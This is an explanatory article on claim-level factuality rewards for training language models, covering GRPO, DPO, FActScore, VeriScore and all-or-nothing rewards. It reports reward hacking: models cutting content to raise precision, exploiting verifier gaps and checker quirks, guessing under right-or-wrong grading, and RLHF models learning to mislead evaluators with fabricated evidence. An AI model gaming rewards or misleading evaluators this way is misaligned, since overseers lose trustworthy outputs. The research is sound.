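# Claim-level factuality rewards in reinforcement learning and how models game them

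## What a factuality reward is

A factuality reward is a score given to a language model's answers during training, based on how well evidence supports the statements in them. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. Training with the reward adjusts the numbers in the model that determine those probabilities, so that higher-scoring answers become more likely.

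To compute a claim-level factuality reward, software splits an answer into individual statements, checks each one against evidence such as web pages, and combines the verdicts into a number. Most rewards instead measure whether people prefer an answer or whether its final result is correct.

### Hallucination

Factuality rewards are meant to reduce hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as a model confidently giving a false answer. For example, in November 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT offered a term from statistics, Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained, which means declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know".

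Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A model can learn spelling and grammar because their patterns recur constantly, but a private person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear only once, in an obituary. They prove, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. This result applies only to pretraining, however, and developers use rewards in the further training they do before releasing a model.

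### How a reward changes a model

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers and then apply reinforcement learning. In each round, the model writes several answers to a prompt. The answers differ because the model draws its tokens at random. A reward function scores each answer, and an update makes the model more likely to write the high-scoring answers and less likely to write the low-scoring ones. Researchers call this online reinforcement learning because the updated model writes the answers for the next round.

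Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, is a common way to carry out the update. Older methods train a second model to estimate how good an answer ought to be, which costs a lot of memory and computation. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group instead. The resulting number is the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

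Suppose four answers to one prompt earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update raises the probability of every token in the two better answers and lowers the probability of every token in the two worse ones, pushing hardest on the best and worst answers. A reward of 0.5 therefore lowers an answer's probability in this group, but would raise it in a group where the other answers earned 0.2. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

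Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If one answer out of eight earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful answer has an advantage of about 2.6. If four of the eight succeed, each successful answer has an advantage of 1. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model with a claim-level reward, uses a variant that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

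Training of this kind normally includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and the training objective subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. A larger multiple keeps the model closer to the reference model.

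Rafailov and colleagues also proposed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed collection of answer pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on the update. DPO is mathematically equivalent to maximizing a reward under a KL penalty, but it doesn't require generating and scoring new answers during training.

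The effect of DPO on factuality depends on where the pairs come from. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to build factuality into this stage of training, taught Llama-2 7B to write biographies and measured the percentage of facts in them that Wikipedia supports. When the model wrote both answers in each pair and they were ranked by that percentage, DPO raised its score from 37.9% to 41.6%. When the better answers came from the same model with access to retrieved documents, those answers were more accurate, at 55.4%, but the trained model's score fell from 35.7% to 23.5%. Lin and colleagues think this happened because the documents contained facts the model had never learned, so it learned to state unfamiliar details without documents to support them. This is an argument for training on a model's own answers, as online reinforcement learning does.

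### Why the usual rewards let false statements through

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. False statements lower this reward only when the people comparing the answers notice them, and the reward also depends on features other than accuracy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that people tend to choose longer answers, and that agreement with the user's beliefs is one of the best predictors of preference. Lin and colleagues found that a reward favouring longer and more detailed answers leads a model to make more false claims. They also suspect that a single overall score covering tone, helpfulness and much else gives factual accuracy too little weight.

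A preference reward does not distinguish correct answers from answers that human evaluators believe are correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured correctness and evaluators' belief separately, on question-answering and programming tasks with automatically checkable results. RLHF increased approval but barely changed correctness. The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with fabricated or selectively chosen evidence.

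Rewards for final-answer correctness avoid this problem because a program compares the result with a known solution, but they can encourage guessing. If a correct answer earns a point and anything else earns none, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer, while a guess has some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is always the better strategy under any such right-or-wrong grading. They compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answers almost every question and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

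Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, measured the effects of both kinds of reward on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives their averages over four sets of factual questions, which the model answered either from memory or with retrieved documents.

| Training | Wrong, from memory | Correct, from memory | Wrong, with documents | Correct, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.1% | 32.1% | 54.1% | 37.7% |
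| Human preference (RLHF) | 57.8% | 20.7% | 49.6% | 42.9% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.3% | 36.7% | 47.7% | 52.2% |

Both rewards reduced the number of wrong answers when the model had documents, but increased it when the model answered from memory. In the bottom row, wrong and correct answers add up to almost 100%, so the model had stopped abstaining. The right-or-wrong reward made the model more accurate, which also reduced errors when documents supplied the facts it lacked, but when nothing supplied them the model guessed.

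A reward for the final answer also ignores the reasoning before it. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning, got wrong. Most of R1's errors came from false steps in the reasoning. The paper suggests this happened because the training reward did not score those steps, though it did not test that explanation directly at that point. Chen and colleagues report a similar gap in long answers. Across six benchmarks, R1's hallucination rate was on average 10 percentage points higher than V3's, and the rate for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, was 13 points higher than its non-reasoning counterpart's. Researchers dispute how much of this is due to reinforcement learning itself. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites one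 study in which supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, and another in which reinforcement learning often increased it even after supervised fine-tuning.

### Short questions and long answers

Research on factuality rewards works in two settings, and results from one often fail to carry over to the other.

In the short setting, each question has a known answer of a few words, such as the years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. A grader compares the model's reply with the known answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of questions marked correct, the hallucination rate is the share marked incorrect, and the abstention rate is the share marked not attempted. The reward can be as simple as a fixed number of points for each outcome, but it is hard to decide how many points an abstention should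 earn.

Long-form prompts ask for a biography, an explanation or a report, and they have no answer key. Two good biographies of one person may share only half their facts. Chen and colleagues note that no method can check such a text as certainly as a calculator checks a sum, and that even the strongest language models judge the factuality of long answers unreliably because they also hallucinate. The reward therefore has to be computed from individual claims.

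In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with KnowRL and FAITH, two rewards designed for short questions, and then gave it long-form prompts. The answers grew long and imprecise with KnowRL and shrank to one word with FAITH.

### A biography in ten claims

An atomic claim is a statement that carries one piece of information and that a reader can check on its own. Suppose a model, when asked about an invented botanist, writes this:

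> Orla Tennefoss was a Norwegian botanist, born in Bergen in 1891. She studied in Copenhagen and specialized in mosses. In 1923 she led an expedition to Svalbard, and she later published a field guide to Arctic mosses. She taught herself Russian.

The text contains ten atomic claims:

1. Tennefoss was a botanist.
2. She was Norwegian.
3. She was born in Bergen.
4. She was born in 1891.
5. She studied in Copenhagen.
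6. She specialized in mosses.
7. She led an expedition to Svalbard.
8. The expedition took place in 1923.
9. She published a field guide to Arctic mosses.
10. She taught herself Russian.

A verifier, the model or program that compares claims with evidence, looks her up in an encyclopedia. The entry gives her birth year as 1894 and the year of the expedition as 1926, and it contains nothing about Russian. The verifier marks the other seven claims as supported.

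If an answer makes T claims and S of them are supported, its factual precision is S/T, here 7/10 or 70%. Its hallucination rate is the remaining 30%. Both measures treat the claim about Russian the same as the two wrong dates, although it may be true and merely missing from the encyclopedia. The answer's detail level is S, here 7.

Factual recall, or coverage, is the share of the facts a good answer should contain that this one does contain. Unlike precision and detail level, it accounts for what the answer leaves out. If a good biography of Tennefoss would contain 20 facts, and the seven supported claims are all among them, recall is 7/20, or 35%. In practice nobody has the list of 20, so Amatya and colleagues follow a common shortcut. They fix a number K in advance and compute recall as S/K, up to a maximum of 1. With K set to 20, the shortcut also gives 35%, but it would give the same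 score if the seven supported claims were about the geology of Svalbard. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) instead draws up a list of the information each question calls for.

The table compares the biography with two other replies that the model might have given.

| Reply | Claims (T) | Supported (S) | Precision | Recall, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full biography | 10 | 7 | 70% | 35% |
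| "Orla Tennefoss was a botanist." | 1 | 1 | 100% | 5% |
| "I don't know." | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% |

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A factuality reward is especially vulnerable to it because the training procedure can't measure truth directly. It measures whether one program extracted a claim and another found evidence for it, and both programs make mistakes. Reinforcement learning reinforces the highest-scoring answer in a group, whether that answer was accurate or the checker missed its errors. Even with a perfect checker, a model could more easily raise its score by stating less. To raise the biography's precision from 70% to 100% without dropping claims, the model would have to learn two dates and find a source for the Russian. It can get the same score by deleting the three unsupported claims,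 or everything except one supported claim. Chen and colleagues note that one correct fact and fifty correct facts both earn perfect precision, and the single fact is far easier to produce. When they trained on a factuality score alone, their model's answers became much shorter and less detailed. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes models that avoided hallucinations by putting less information in their answers. Adding a reward for detail creates another way to game the score, since a model could recite one accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question and do well on both precision and detail.

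## How claims are extracted and checked during training

Turning an answer into a factuality score takes five steps. A language model splits the answer into claims, and then it or another model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. A search engine or document index supplies evidence, a verifier judges each claim against that evidence, and a program counts the verdicts.

The biography of Orla Tennefoss contains the sentence "In 1923 she led an expedition to Svalbard". Splitting it into claims gives "She led an expedition to Svalbard" and "The expedition took place in 1923". Neither works as a search query, because neither identifies the woman or the expedition. The rewritten claims, "Orla Tennefoss led an expedition to Svalbard" and "Orla Tennefoss's expedition to Svalbard took place in 1923", both lead to her encyclopedia entry. The verifier accepts the first claim and rejects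 the second, because the entry dates the expedition to 1926.

The instructions given to the extracting model determine what counts as a claim. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) includes its instructions in full. The model must split sentences that join facts with "and", replace pronouns with names, and leave out opinions, advice and instructions. It must also copy claims exactly, even if they look wrong. This guards against the model correcting a false date, for example. Hedged statements still count if documentation or user reports could back them. If an answer says a plant "may be" poisonous, the extractor records the link between the plant and poisoning.

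### From FActScore to VeriScore

Researchers first built this procedure to evaluate finished models. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scores atomic facts instead of whole sentences because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts. It counts a fact as correct if its source, Wikipedia, supports it, regardless of whether the fact is true.

Claim extraction and checking relied at first on human annotators. In one study, three systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and paid annotators corrected machine-made lists of the facts in them and labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. This cost about $4 per biography because each contained 26 to 41 facts on average. Two annotators labelling the same biographies agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the system.

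The automatic version retrieves Wikipedia passages, puts them in a prompt with the fact and the words "True or False?", and compares the probabilities that a language model assigns to the two answers. Min and colleagues report that its scores fall within 2 percentage points of the human ones, but no single version did so for all three systems. The version that came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 for PerplexityAI, which has a search engine.

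Those figures also describe averages, in which mistakes can cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than the smaller LLaMA model did, but its overall scores were often further from the human ones because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts. LLaMA, combined with a second test, both accepted unsupported facts and rejected supported ones. Cancellation helps when ranking models by their average over hundreds of biographies. It helps much less in reinforcement learning, which compares a few answers to one prompt, so a single wrong verdict can rank the worse answer higher.

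Biographies are also easy to check because they are full of names and dates that an encyclopedia records. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Google DeepMind released in 2024, extended the method to other topics. FActScore left pronouns in place, so it produced claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game." SAFE added a step that rewrites vague references and another that drops claims not worth checking. It also replaced the fixed copy of Wikipedia with Google Search and used GPT-3.5-turbo as the language model, according to the benchmark paper *HalluLens* (2025).

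Changing the source used to check claims may matter less than changing how claims are extracted, at least on encyclopedic topics. To save money, *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE with a Wikipedia retriever instead of Google. The number of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with the number from the original SAFE, and the number of unsupported claims correlated at 0.82. These correlations compare two automatic checkers, so they don't measure how often either was right.

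*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes several faults in SAFE. SAFE took 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another with GPT-4, and its relevance check sometimes discarded claims that a search could have settled. It also extracted nearly everything as a claim, including "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". It split one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Such overlap makes one statement count as four in the final score.

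VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with any details of time and place a reader needs to identify it. The extractor works through the answer one sentence at a time. It also sees up to three sentences before each one and one after, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate rewriting step. Each claim then serves as a Google query, and the verifier gets the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results. The extractor found about 3 claims per 100 sentences in short stories and 231 per 100 in continuations of non-fiction books.

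Three annotators compared the claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. This somewhat overstates the gap. The annotators had to pick the list with the least unverifiable content, but Song and colleagues had saved time and money by switching off SAFE's relevance check, which is meant to remove such content.

Verdicts were harder to get right. The three annotators all agreed on 82% of the 50 claims they each checked. Song and colleagues' best fine-tuned verifier, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, reached an F1 score of 0.84 against the human labels, where 1 is a perfect match. At that level, a few of the verdicts on a 30-claim answer will usually be wrong.

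VeriScore remains in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025), an attempt at a faster metric, builds on VeriScore because it suits more kinds of text than its predecessors. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 handling the steps that need a language model.

### Two rules for unsettled claims

Song and colleagues also had the annotators label 320 claims as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, based on the search results. Only nine were contradicted, while 135 were inconclusive. Some of the inconclusive claims were too vague to check, such as a claim about an unidentified systematic review. For others, the results covered only part of the claim. One claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, but no single search result mentioned both the stuffed tigers and the era.

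A checker needs a rule for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, and two rules are in use. Under "supported by evidence", a claim passes only if the evidence backs every part of it, so these claims fail. Under "not contradicted by evidence", a claim passes unless some evidence conflicts with it, so they pass. FActScore and VeriScore use the "supported by evidence" rule. VeriScore's verifier merges contradicted and inconclusive claims into one unsupported class, partly because language models did worse when they had to choose among three labels.

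The rule can change the score more than the model's errors do. The table sorts three sets of claims by verdict. The largest comes from *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu, 2025), which used a language model to check about 693,000 claims written by Qwen2.5-14B against a copy of Wikipedia.

| Claims | Supported (pass under both rules) | Contradicted (fail under both) | Unsettled (pass only under "not contradicted") |
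|---|---|---|---|
| Tennefoss biography, 10 claims | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Song and colleagues, 320 claims, human labels | 55.0% | 2.8% | 42.2% |
| Li and colleagues, 693,000 claims, model labels | 79.6% | 3.8% | 16.6% |

Of the human-labelled claims, 55% pass under the rule "supported by evidence" and 97% pass under "not contradicted by evidence". A model can exploit a weakness in either rule. "Supported by evidence" penalizes true statements that the sources happen to lack, which will be common for obscure people and recent events. "Not contradicted by evidence" accepts invented claims whenever no document addresses them, and models invent most about obscure subjects.

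A claim's absence from a source is stronger evidence against it when the source is more complete. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI's biographies. Thirteen of these each contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence. Another seven could be identified as unsupported only by reading the whole page, as when an actress's entry didn't mention a film and the film's entry didn't mention her. The credit's absence from both pages is good reason to doubt it, but its absence from ten search snippets would prove very little.

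The rules also give different results when the search fails. If a search returns irrelevant pages, "supported by evidence" rejects even a true claim, which lowers its answer's reward relative to the others in the group, while "not contradicted by evidence" accepts the claim. If every page retrieved for a prompt is irrelevant, all the answers get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group under GRPO, which Chen, Asai and colleagues consider better than learning from noise.

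### Making the check fast enough to train on

Online reinforcement learning has to score each new answer before it can update the model, so the scores cannot be prepared in advance. Most work before 2025 avoided this by training with DPO, which requires running a checker only once.

Li and colleagues use 64 prompts with eight answers each, or 512 answers, for every training update. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by Chen and colleagues at Meta, reports that the original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. At that speed, checking 512 answers one after another would take 17 hours, and a run needs hundreds of updates. Checking was also expensive in 2024, when Song and colleagues spent $1,038 on commercial models to evaluate 400 answers, or about $2.60 each.

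The original program spent most of the two minutes waiting. It extracted claims from one sentence, waited for the result, and went on to the next sentence. Sentences and claims can be processed in any order, since each sentence carries its own context and each claim has its own evidence. Chen and colleagues sent the extraction requests for all the sentences in an answer to the language model as one batch, and did the same with the verification requests. They also made the Google searches asynchronous, so the program could do other work while waiting for results. Average time per answer fell to under five seconds.

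Eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, running on 32 Nvidia H100 processors, extracted and verified the claims. A web server passed them requests from the machines doing the training. The model being trained had only 8 billion parameters and used another 40 processors, 32 to update it and eight to generate its answers, so fact-checking used over two-fifths of the total. The run covered about 3,900 prompts with four answers each. Verifying those answers one at a time would have taken about 22 days at two minutes each, compared with about 22 hours at five seconds each.

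Li and colleagues found a similar gain on far less hardware. They ran VeriScore with a 14-billion-parameter model on two H100s. Sending up to 100 requests at once instead of one at a time cut the average time per answer from 235 seconds to 10.9. The computation did not shrink, because the model still had to process about 336,000 tokens of instructions, context and search results to check one answer.

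Because of the cost, Chen and colleagues did not have people check the faster checker's verdicts, and they acknowledge that a model trained against one checker may learn that checker's quirks. As a partial safeguard, they reserved the original VeriScore, which has its own fine-tuned extractor and verifier, for the final evaluation. This would expose habits that only suit the Llama checker. But both versions use the same search engine and the same rule for unsettled claims, so errors from those sources could go undetected by both.

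### One pass over cached evidence

Chen, Asai and colleagues reduce computation with a binary retrieval-augmented reward. An answer gets 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the whole answer and a small set of documents, and 0 otherwise. This avoids searching the web during training and splitting answers into claims.

The researchers run the web searches before training. They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and kept those whose replies contained checkable facts. For each prompt, they used the existing reply as a Google query, downloaded up to ten pages, and stored the text. They discarded prompts with fewer than three pages because so few pages rarely provide enough evidence to check the claims.

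When the model in training writes a new answer, a keyword-matching method called BM25 picks the eight most relevant 512-token passages from the pages stored for that prompt. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, gets the prompt, the answer and the passages, and must name any contradiction it finds. Its instructions use the standard "not contradicted by evidence", so a wrong date, name, number or cause counts as an error, but an omission or a statement that the documents don't mention does not.

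The single pass saves work by processing the evidence once for the whole answer, with eight passages totaling about 4,100 tokens. Chen, Asai and colleagues also built a VeriScore reward on the same stored pages, which retrieves about 1,000 tokens for every claim. Qwen3-8B's biographies contained 30 claims on average before training, so checking one biography this way would take about 30,000 tokens of evidence, plus the work of extracting the claims. In practice, the single pass processed two to four times as many answers in the same time, depending on their length. It ran on eight H100s, with four copies of the verifier.

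This makes the check less accurate. The stored pages match what an OpenAI model once wrote in reply to the prompt, and a new answer may make different claims. Eight passages chosen for their similarity to the whole answer may also contain nothing about a detail it mentions in passing. Under the "not contradicted by evidence" standard, both gaps count in the answer's favour. Chen, Asai and colleagues accept that the cache will miss some information, but argue that having relevant documents for each prompt makes it likely that a false answer will be contradicted. That argument seems reasonable for well-documented subjects but weaker for obscure ones.

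The rule for unsettled claims and the single pass are separate choices. To find out which change mattered in training, Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried a reward that still split responses into claims but counted the share of claims not contradicted.

### Verifiers that don't search

A verifier can also work without documents. The simplest version asks a language model whether a claim is true and uses the probability it gives to "true", often written P(True), as the score. Min and colleagues tested a similar method in 2023, and it did badly. Without any passages, ChatGPT accepted 90% of the facts in biographies it had written, while human annotators had found 58% supported. When it was given passages retrieved from Wikipedia, its estimate fell to 65%.

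Newer models check claims more accurately when the prompt includes examples of the task. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on claims of which half were supported and half refuted, so guessing would score 50%. With examples in the prompt, the models judged 78% to 82% of the claims correctly. Without examples, the 14-billion-parameter model scored only 65%, which suggests that accuracy depends considerably on the prompt.

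Agreement across samples is another signal of accuracy, because a model that answers the same question several times tends to repeat facts it has learned well and vary the details it makes up. Li and colleagues describe work that treats the majority answer among several samples as correct and rewards the model for matching it. GRPO already generates a group of answers for every prompt, so checking agreement on short questions takes little extra computation. Long answers need more language-model calls to match claims that are phrased differently. The check misses false beliefs that the model holds firmly, because they appear in every sample.

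Probes take even less compute. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token, to predict whether a statement is false. The activations already exist once the model has written the text, so most of the work is collecting labelled claims to train the probe. Using a probe as a reward carries an unusual risk, because reinforcement learning changes the network that produces the activations, and the probe may stop distinguishing true statements from false ones as that happens.

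Li and colleagues trained a full language model to score the truthfulness of claims. For each of about 13,000 questions, they sampled eight answers from Qwen2.5-14B before any reinforcement learning, extracted the claims, and checked them once against the July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. They trained the truthfulness model on the supported and refuted claims and left out the unsettled ones. Because refuted claims were scarce, they made three copies of each and used only some of the supported ones, for a ratio of two supported claims to one refuted. During reinforcement learning, the model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 without consulting any document, and the reward includes the average score. They measure coverage with a checklist of verified facts for each question, drawn from the same eight answers.

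On balanced test sets of 3,000 claims, the trained verifiers matched the reference labels 82% to 83% of the time, only one to four points better than the same models with examples in the prompt. Another language model assigned those labels using Wikipedia passages, so the figure measures agreement with a search-based checker.

Balanced tests also make a verifier's rejections look more reliable than they are in practice, where false claims are rare. Of the 14-billion-parameter model's claims that could be settled using Wikipedia, fewer than 5% were refuted. Suppose a verifier that is right 83% of the time, on both true and false claims, checks 1,000 such claims. It catches about 38 of the 46 false ones but also rejects about 160 true ones, so four in five of its rejections are mistakes. Li and colleagues average the scores without a cut-off, which reduces the effect, but much of the penalty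 will still fall on true claims.

The method's main attraction is speed. Under the same parallel conditions as before, the full reward, including the checklist, took 2.0 seconds per answer, against 10.6 for FActScore and 10.9 for VeriScore. It made no searches and processed about 1,500 tokens per answer. In a real training run, computing the reward took 127 seconds per update, compared with 1,056 for a FActScore reward. Generating the answers took 35 seconds per update with either reward. Preparing the checklists and training the verifiers took about 20 hours on four H100s, which the faster updates make up for after roughly 80 updates.

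A verifier of this kind can judge claims only by what its underlying model learned in pretraining, and Li and colleagues build theirs from the same pretrained model they go on to train. If that model has a fact wrong, the reward may reinforce the mistake. Li and colleagues expect the Wikipedia labels to correct some of these errors, and they accept that the reward teaches a model to state what it already knows and cannot teach it new facts.

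## Scoring a whole response: share of correct claims or all-or-nothing

Once a verifier has judged the claims in an answer, the reward function combines the verdicts into one number for training. The older choice is factual precision, the share of claims that pass. The main alternative is an all-or-nothing score, which is 1 if no claim fails and 0 otherwise.

Two of the ten claims in the biography of Orla Tennefoss give wrong dates, and the encyclopedia doesn't settle whether she taught herself Russian. The biography's precision is 0.7 if unsettled claims fail and 0.8 if they pass. Its all-or-nothing score is 0 either way. Correcting her birth year adds 0.1 to the precision and nothing to the all-or-nothing score. Correcting the date of the expedition as well raises the all-or-nothing score to 1 if unsettled claims pass. If they fail, the score stays at 0 until the model also drops the claim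 about Russian.

### Ranking answers by precision

Researchers first used precision to rank answers for DPO, which needs only pairs with the better answer marked. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built such pairs without human labels and called the method FactTune. They used Llama-1-7B to generate ten short biographies of each of 288 well-known people and, for each of 150 medical conditions, six answers to each of six questions. FActScore checked every answer against Wikipedia, and the answer with the higher precision in each pair counted as better. With no ties, this would give 45 pairs per person, or 12,960 in all, and 13,500 pairs of medical answers.

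The table shows the average number of correct and wrong claims per answer for Llama-2-7B on people and conditions outside the training set.

| Llama-2-7B version | Biographies: correct / wrong | Precision | Medical answers: correct / wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on sample answers | 13.5 / 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 62.7% |
| Chat version, trained with RLHF | 21.4 / 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 61.9% |
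| FactTune | 19.3 / 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 80.9% |

Compared with the fine-tuned model, FactTune more than halved the errors and increased the number of correct claims, so in this case ranking by precision didn't remove content from the answers. The abstract reports that the error rate on biographies fell by 53% relative to the chat version, but the table shows a fall from 22.6% to 12.0%, which is 47%. The 53% is the share of the error rate that remained.

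An earlier version of the paper, by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), includes a check by paid human raters, who used the relevant Wikipedia article to count the facts and errors in answers from Llama-1-7B. For biographies, precision by their count rose from 58% to 85%, about the same gain as FActScore measured. For medical answers it rose from 66% to 84%, a gain of 18 points compared with 27 by FActScore, so the automatic checker overstated the improvement for medical answers. GPT-4 also judged FactTune's answers more fluent than the fine-tuned model's in only 33 of 100 comparisons.

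FactTune trained only on prompts that called for facts. Lin and colleagues applied the idea to Llama-2 70B as a general assistant, which also has to write stories and give advice. In their method, FLAME, the model picks out the instructions that need a factual answer. For each of these, they sampled four answers and paired the most precise with the least precise. They discarded pairs whose helpfulness differed by more than half a point on a scale of 1 to 5, so that the model would learn from the difference in accuracy. They mixed the remaining pairs with ordinary helpfulness pairs for DPO. In the fine-tuning stage before DPO, they replaced human-written answers to factual instructions with answers from the pretrained model, to avoid teaching it facts it didn't know.

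FLAME raised precision on biographies to 47.9%, from 42.3% for the same training without the factuality steps. Wrong claims fell from 35.0 to 28.5 per biography, and correct ones rose slightly, from 24.6 to 25.9. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied instructions, a GPT-4 judge preferred FLAME's answers to those of the model trained without the factuality steps 51.2% of the time, so its answers were about as helpful. Training on the factuality pairs alone raised precision almost as much, to 47.1%, but without a second signal to keep the answers useful, the win rate was only 40.8% and biographies had just 19.8 correct claims.

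Ranking also discards the size of the difference in precision. DPO treats a pair with precisions of 0.9 and 0.3 the same as a pair with 0.62 and 0.60, although one wrong verdict could easily reverse the order of the second pair. Lin and colleagues tried using every pair that differed by at least 0.2, instead of only the best and worst answers. This gave them 5,126 pairs instead of 3,315, but precision barely changed.

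Length is another problem. Chen and colleagues at Meta point out that more precise answers are often shorter because they lack the false statements, so DPO learns to produce much shorter answers. They matched their preference pairs for length and dropped any prompt without a suitable pair, which left about 3,700.

Offline training is still under development. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) adds a yes-or-no factuality label to each answer, to correct for pairs in which the preferred answer is the less factual one. The pairs come from the model before training, and Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that this limits the method. Even the better answers in their pairs contained errors, which stayed in the training data as the model changed.

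### A reward of 1 or 0

The main example of all-or-nothing scoring is the binary retrieval-augmented reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues, with its single check of the whole answer against stored web pages. As a formula, it is:

reward(x, y) = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between answer y and the passages for prompt x, otherwise 0

Training maximizes the average of this reward minus a KL penalty:

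reward(x, y) − β × log( P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x) )

P is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, P_ref is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximizes this objective exactly gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers without a contradiction all have the same multiplier, so they become more likely while their probabilities stay in the same proportions to one another. Chen, Asai and colleagues present this theoretical result in the 2026 version of their paper and use it to explain why the model keeps its other abilities.

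The table shows an invented example with β set to 0.5. The original model has three possible answers to a prompt, and the flawed one has one wrong claim out of 20.

| Possible answer | Original probability | After all-or-nothing reward | After precision reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, all correct | 20% | 51% | 21% |
| Brief, all correct | 10% | 25% | 11% |
| 20 claims, one wrong | 70% | 24% | 68% |

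With either reward, the detailed correct answer remains twice as likely as the brief one. Both rewards give every flawless answer the same score, so the theoretical result isn't by itself a reason to prefer all-or-nothing scoring. The rewards differ mainly on the flawed answer, which scores 0.95 for precision, nearly as much as a perfect answer, so a precision reward barely discourages it. These figures assume a perfect verifier and training that reaches the exact optimum, and real runs have neither.

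### The odds of a flawless answer

All-or-nothing scoring becomes much harsher as answers get longer. If each claim is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with 5 claims is fully correct 77% of the time (0.95^5). An answer with 20 claims is fully correct only 36% of the time, although the average precision of both is 95%.

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward, so the last column of the table gives the chance that a group of eight answers contains at least one pass and one failure. Eight is the number of answers that Chen, Asai and colleagues sample for each prompt.

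| Accuracy of each claim | Claims per answer | Chance that an answer is fully correct | Chance that a group of eight is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 77% | 87% |
| 95% | 20 | 36% | 97% |
| 95% | 50 | 8% | 47% |
| 80% | 5 | 33% | 96% |
| 80% | 20 | 1% | 9% |

The best argument for partial credit is that all-or-nothing scoring fails nearly every long answer from a model that makes many mistakes, and gives an answer with one error no more than an answer with ten. Scoring by precision still separates these answers, so the model can improve a little at a time. Flawless answers are more common than the table suggests, though, because errors cluster. A model tends to get most claims about a familiar subject right and many about an obscure one wrong.

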